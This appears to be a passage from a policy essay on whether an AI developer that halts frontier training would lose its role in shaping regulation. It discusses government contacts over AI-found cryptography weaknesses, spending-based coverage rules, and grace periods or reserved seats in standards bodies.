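A clearer case of access that no definition grants became public in December 2026. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They don't affect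 the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the testing centre CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

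Some of this contact may have run through existing arrangements, since the June order gives the NSA a testing role and CAISI has agreements with the main developers. But officials were interested because the companies had made a discovery using models that no one outside the companies had. Company A would be unlikely to have anything comparable to report in 2029 with its 2027 model, even if California still classified it as a frontier developer.

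In this case, the government paid attention to companies with capable models, but that didn't necessarily give them influence. The companies had a say in what to disclose, yet the NSA issued its public warning sooner than they had expected. VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". The NSA talks to developers with new models partly because it wants to control what they release, so a company that halted training would lose those conversations but would also no longer be subject to that control.

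By the end of the week, the two sides were coordinating their public statements to calm fears about encryption (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). The companies' statement cited Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, who had argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers had also become involved over a separate finding, a new attack that unreleased Claude models had discovered on the mathematics behind the new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but VandeHei and Allen report that alarm among cryptographers led to an emergency review group. These experts had no frontier models of their own, but the issues they were responding to came from the companies' models.

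### The argument without its legal premise

The argument is easier to defend without the claim about definitions. In this version, Company A keeps its legal status but gradually loses what made officials want to hear from it.

Company A's knowledge of the newest models goes out of date first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, Chinese developers would match Company A's January 2027 model between July 2027 and January 2028. By then, several other companies would be better able to tell a regulator what the latest models could do. Company A's staff would still understand training and safety testing in general, but they would have less and less first-hand knowledge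 of current systems.

Company A would also have less to offer testers, who mostly want to see models before release.

Policy work would also take up a larger share of the company's revenue as the company shrinks. Suppose its policy staff, lawyers and technical advisers to government cost $20 million a year. That is 0.5% of its revenue in 2026 and almost 7% in 2029. The company could still pay this, but its chief financial officer would certainly question the expense.

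Finally, the people who write the definitions can narrow them. California's yearly review already raises the question of whether a developer is "at the frontier". Standards bodies run by the leading companies could write membership rules that fit companies still training. Such bodies are part of what *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls a national self-governing structure.

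This could happen without anyone being hostile to Company A. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture", on the grounds that giants could afford the rules and startups couldn't. Anthropic says in its own policy that regulators should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A legislator who met these concerns by exempting small companies might also exempt Company A once its revenue had fallen far enough. With little access left, Company A would be poorly placed to object.

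This argument is good, but it shows only that a developer's role is likely to shrink if a halt lasts long enough, not that the developer loses its role when it halts. Company A would still have nearly all its knowledge, money and contacts in August 2027, but much less of each in 2029.

### What a halted company might gain

Halting could also draw attention to a company's policy views. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Axios put the delay in its headline (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next day, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but called for a real pause. A day later, in *On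 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) went through the essay's proposals one by one.

This is only modest evidence that halts attract attention. Anthropic was already one of the most closely watched companies in the world, and Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also proposed federal legislation, so the effect of the delay itself can't be isolated. A leading developer that stopped training altogether would surely get more coverage than the six-week delay did, but perhaps only for a few weeks.

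The effect on recruitment could last longer. VandeHei and Allen relay reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. A company that had halted might attract such people. They couldn't share their former employers' secrets, but they would bring a recent understanding of how frontier models behave, which Company A would be losing. If rivals noticed they were losing good researchers to a company that had halted, Amodei's Race to the Top might even work in that company's favour.

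People also influence policy without training frontier models, as the independent experts who wrote the EU's Code of Practice did. Outside researchers like these have built up trust over many years, and a newly halted developer might not be trusted as much at first. People could easily suspect its motives when it said how fast its former rivals should go, since strict limits on them would protect its old product. But it would know far more about running a frontier lab than most outsiders do.

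Developers have also influenced law by example. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first, and says these frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* argued for writing such practices into law so that developers couldn't later withdraw them. Developers didn't need a seat on any official body to have this influence, but it probably helped that they had models to apply the frameworks to. A framework from a company with no new models might look more like a think tank's paper.

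A halted developer could offer an example of how to stop, which no competitor could. It could publish the evidence that led to the decision, how it protected its weights afterwards, what happened to its staff and chips, and what the halt cost. Amodei describes pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". One company's experience wouldn't settle whether the whole field could pause, but legislators considering a mandatory pause would have reason to study it.

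### Short, permanent and joint halts

A short halt hardly affects a company's policy role. If Company A stopped training on 1 July 2027 for six weeks, it would resume in mid-August with the same memberships and almost the same knowledge. Its legal status would also be the same, because no definition in force would treat it differently for having stopped. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close, but he is talking about competitive position.

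A six-month halt is a harder test of the argument. Company A would resume training on 1 January 2028. With its old chips, a run as large as its first would take about 70 days, until around 10 March, and the company would then need time for fine-tuning and safety tests. Its existing model would stop meeting the Forum's definition in March 2028, so the company would probably have no frontier model, by that definition, for a few months. A competitive run would have to be larger than the old one, which would lengthen that period. But the company would still have the expertise and resources that membership requires, and it would be absent from the frontier for less time than some companies take between major releases.

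The repaired argument applies fully to a permanent halt, and the company should plan on its access shrinking. The decline would be slower for a lab inside a large group, because officials would still want to talk to the parent company about its data centres, cloud business or other products.

If several leading developers halted together, much of the repaired argument would no longer apply. Company A would still have first-hand knowledge of the newest models, because no newer ones would exist. Its customers would have fewer reasons to leave, so its revenue would fall more slowly. Relative tests would also stop getting harder, but Company A would benefit less if rivals had already overtaken it, because a joint halt wouldn't improve its rank.

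The halt would also have to include Chinese developers to last. If only American companies stopped, Chinese models would, by Amodei's figures, catch up within 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks making the risks very small requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research and development soon, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. On this view, a halt is a way to influence policy, although one company acting alone would send a much weaker signal.

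Private coordination also carries legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on an antitrust suit filed in September, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, coordinated to slow AI development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The allegations are unproven, but a company considering a joint halt would have to take the risk seriously. Amodei wants legislation partly because voluntary restraint can't bind everyone: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A legal requirement to pause would also give companies a much better defense against an antitrust claim than a private agreement would.

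Anthropic's current policy makes some delays depend on what competitors do. These commitments cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clearly no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. A delay under these commitments should rarely leave the company far behind, which limits any loss of influence, but they don't commit Anthropic to halting when competitors are close and careless about safety.

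### Rules based on a company's spending

The Carnegie Endowment's proposal for entity-based regulation would cover companies by a measure such as their yearly spending. Under that proposal, the claim that a company falls outside the definitions when it halts training could become largely true. How soon the company fell outside them would depend on which spending counted.

Suppose the trigger is $500 million in a calendar year, and Company A's spending falls as follows.

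| Year | Research and training | Compute for serving customers | Covered if only research and training count | Covered if both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | $1 billion | $700 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | $150 million | $400 million | No | Yes |
| 2029 | $100 million | $200 million | No | No |

Counting the compute that serves customers keeps Company A covered for one more year. Averaging research and training spending over three years has the same effect, since the average falls from $1.05 billion in 2028 to about $417 million in 2029. Either way, the company stops being covered a year before it stops being a large frontier developer in California.

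Drafters would also have to decide whether safety research counts toward the trigger. If it does, a company that stopped training for safety reasons and moved its researchers to safety work could stay above the trigger for as long as it could afford to, while one that stopped because it had run out of money would drop below it. The law would then distinguish the two without anyone having to judge their motives. That seems good for a rule about who takes part in setting standards. It is less attractive for a rule that imposes duties, because the company doing the most safety research would keep the most paperwork.

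A spending trigger would work badly as the only test, because cutting the research budget wouldn't make Company A's old model any less dangerous. Drafters could use a spending test for duties about training and keep a test based on the model for security and incident reports.

### How drafters could keep a halted developer involved

State laws already continue to cover companies that halt training, and extending that coverage would give them few additional policy roles. Private bodies are better placed to protect a halted company's policy role, particularly the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose founders haven't settled its membership rules.

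The simplest remedy is a grace period. A member could keep its place for, say, two years after its last frontier release, which would take Company A to January 2029. A fixed period would also cover companies that had fallen behind for commercial reasons, but that is a small drawback compared with having to decide whose halt was sincere.

A capacity test would assess each year whether a company still had the staff, chips and money to return to the frontier. The Forum has such a test for entry, and extending it to existing members would give them some certainty. The test would keep Company A involved while the company could still reverse its decision, which is also when its rivals and regulators have most reason to care about its plans. But it would favour labs with rich parent companies over independent companies that have made the same decision.

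The founders could instead reserve a seat for former frontier developers. This would suit a permanent halt, when a company has no capacity left but still knows things useful to a standards body. The holder needn't see sensitive details of its rivals' newest models, and a fixed term of three years or so would stop the seat from becoming a reward for past importance. The holder might well want stricter rules for everyone else, but the other members, which would profit from training and so have the opposite interest, could outvote it.

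*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and notes pushback from some competitors, advocates and governments. Smaller developers that never had a leading model could also fairly ask why a former frontier developer should have a seat when they don't. The best answer is probably to give them seats too. A standards body with seats for smaller developers and independent experts would have less need for a special rule about halts, since Company A could move to one of those seats when it stopped being a frontier developer.
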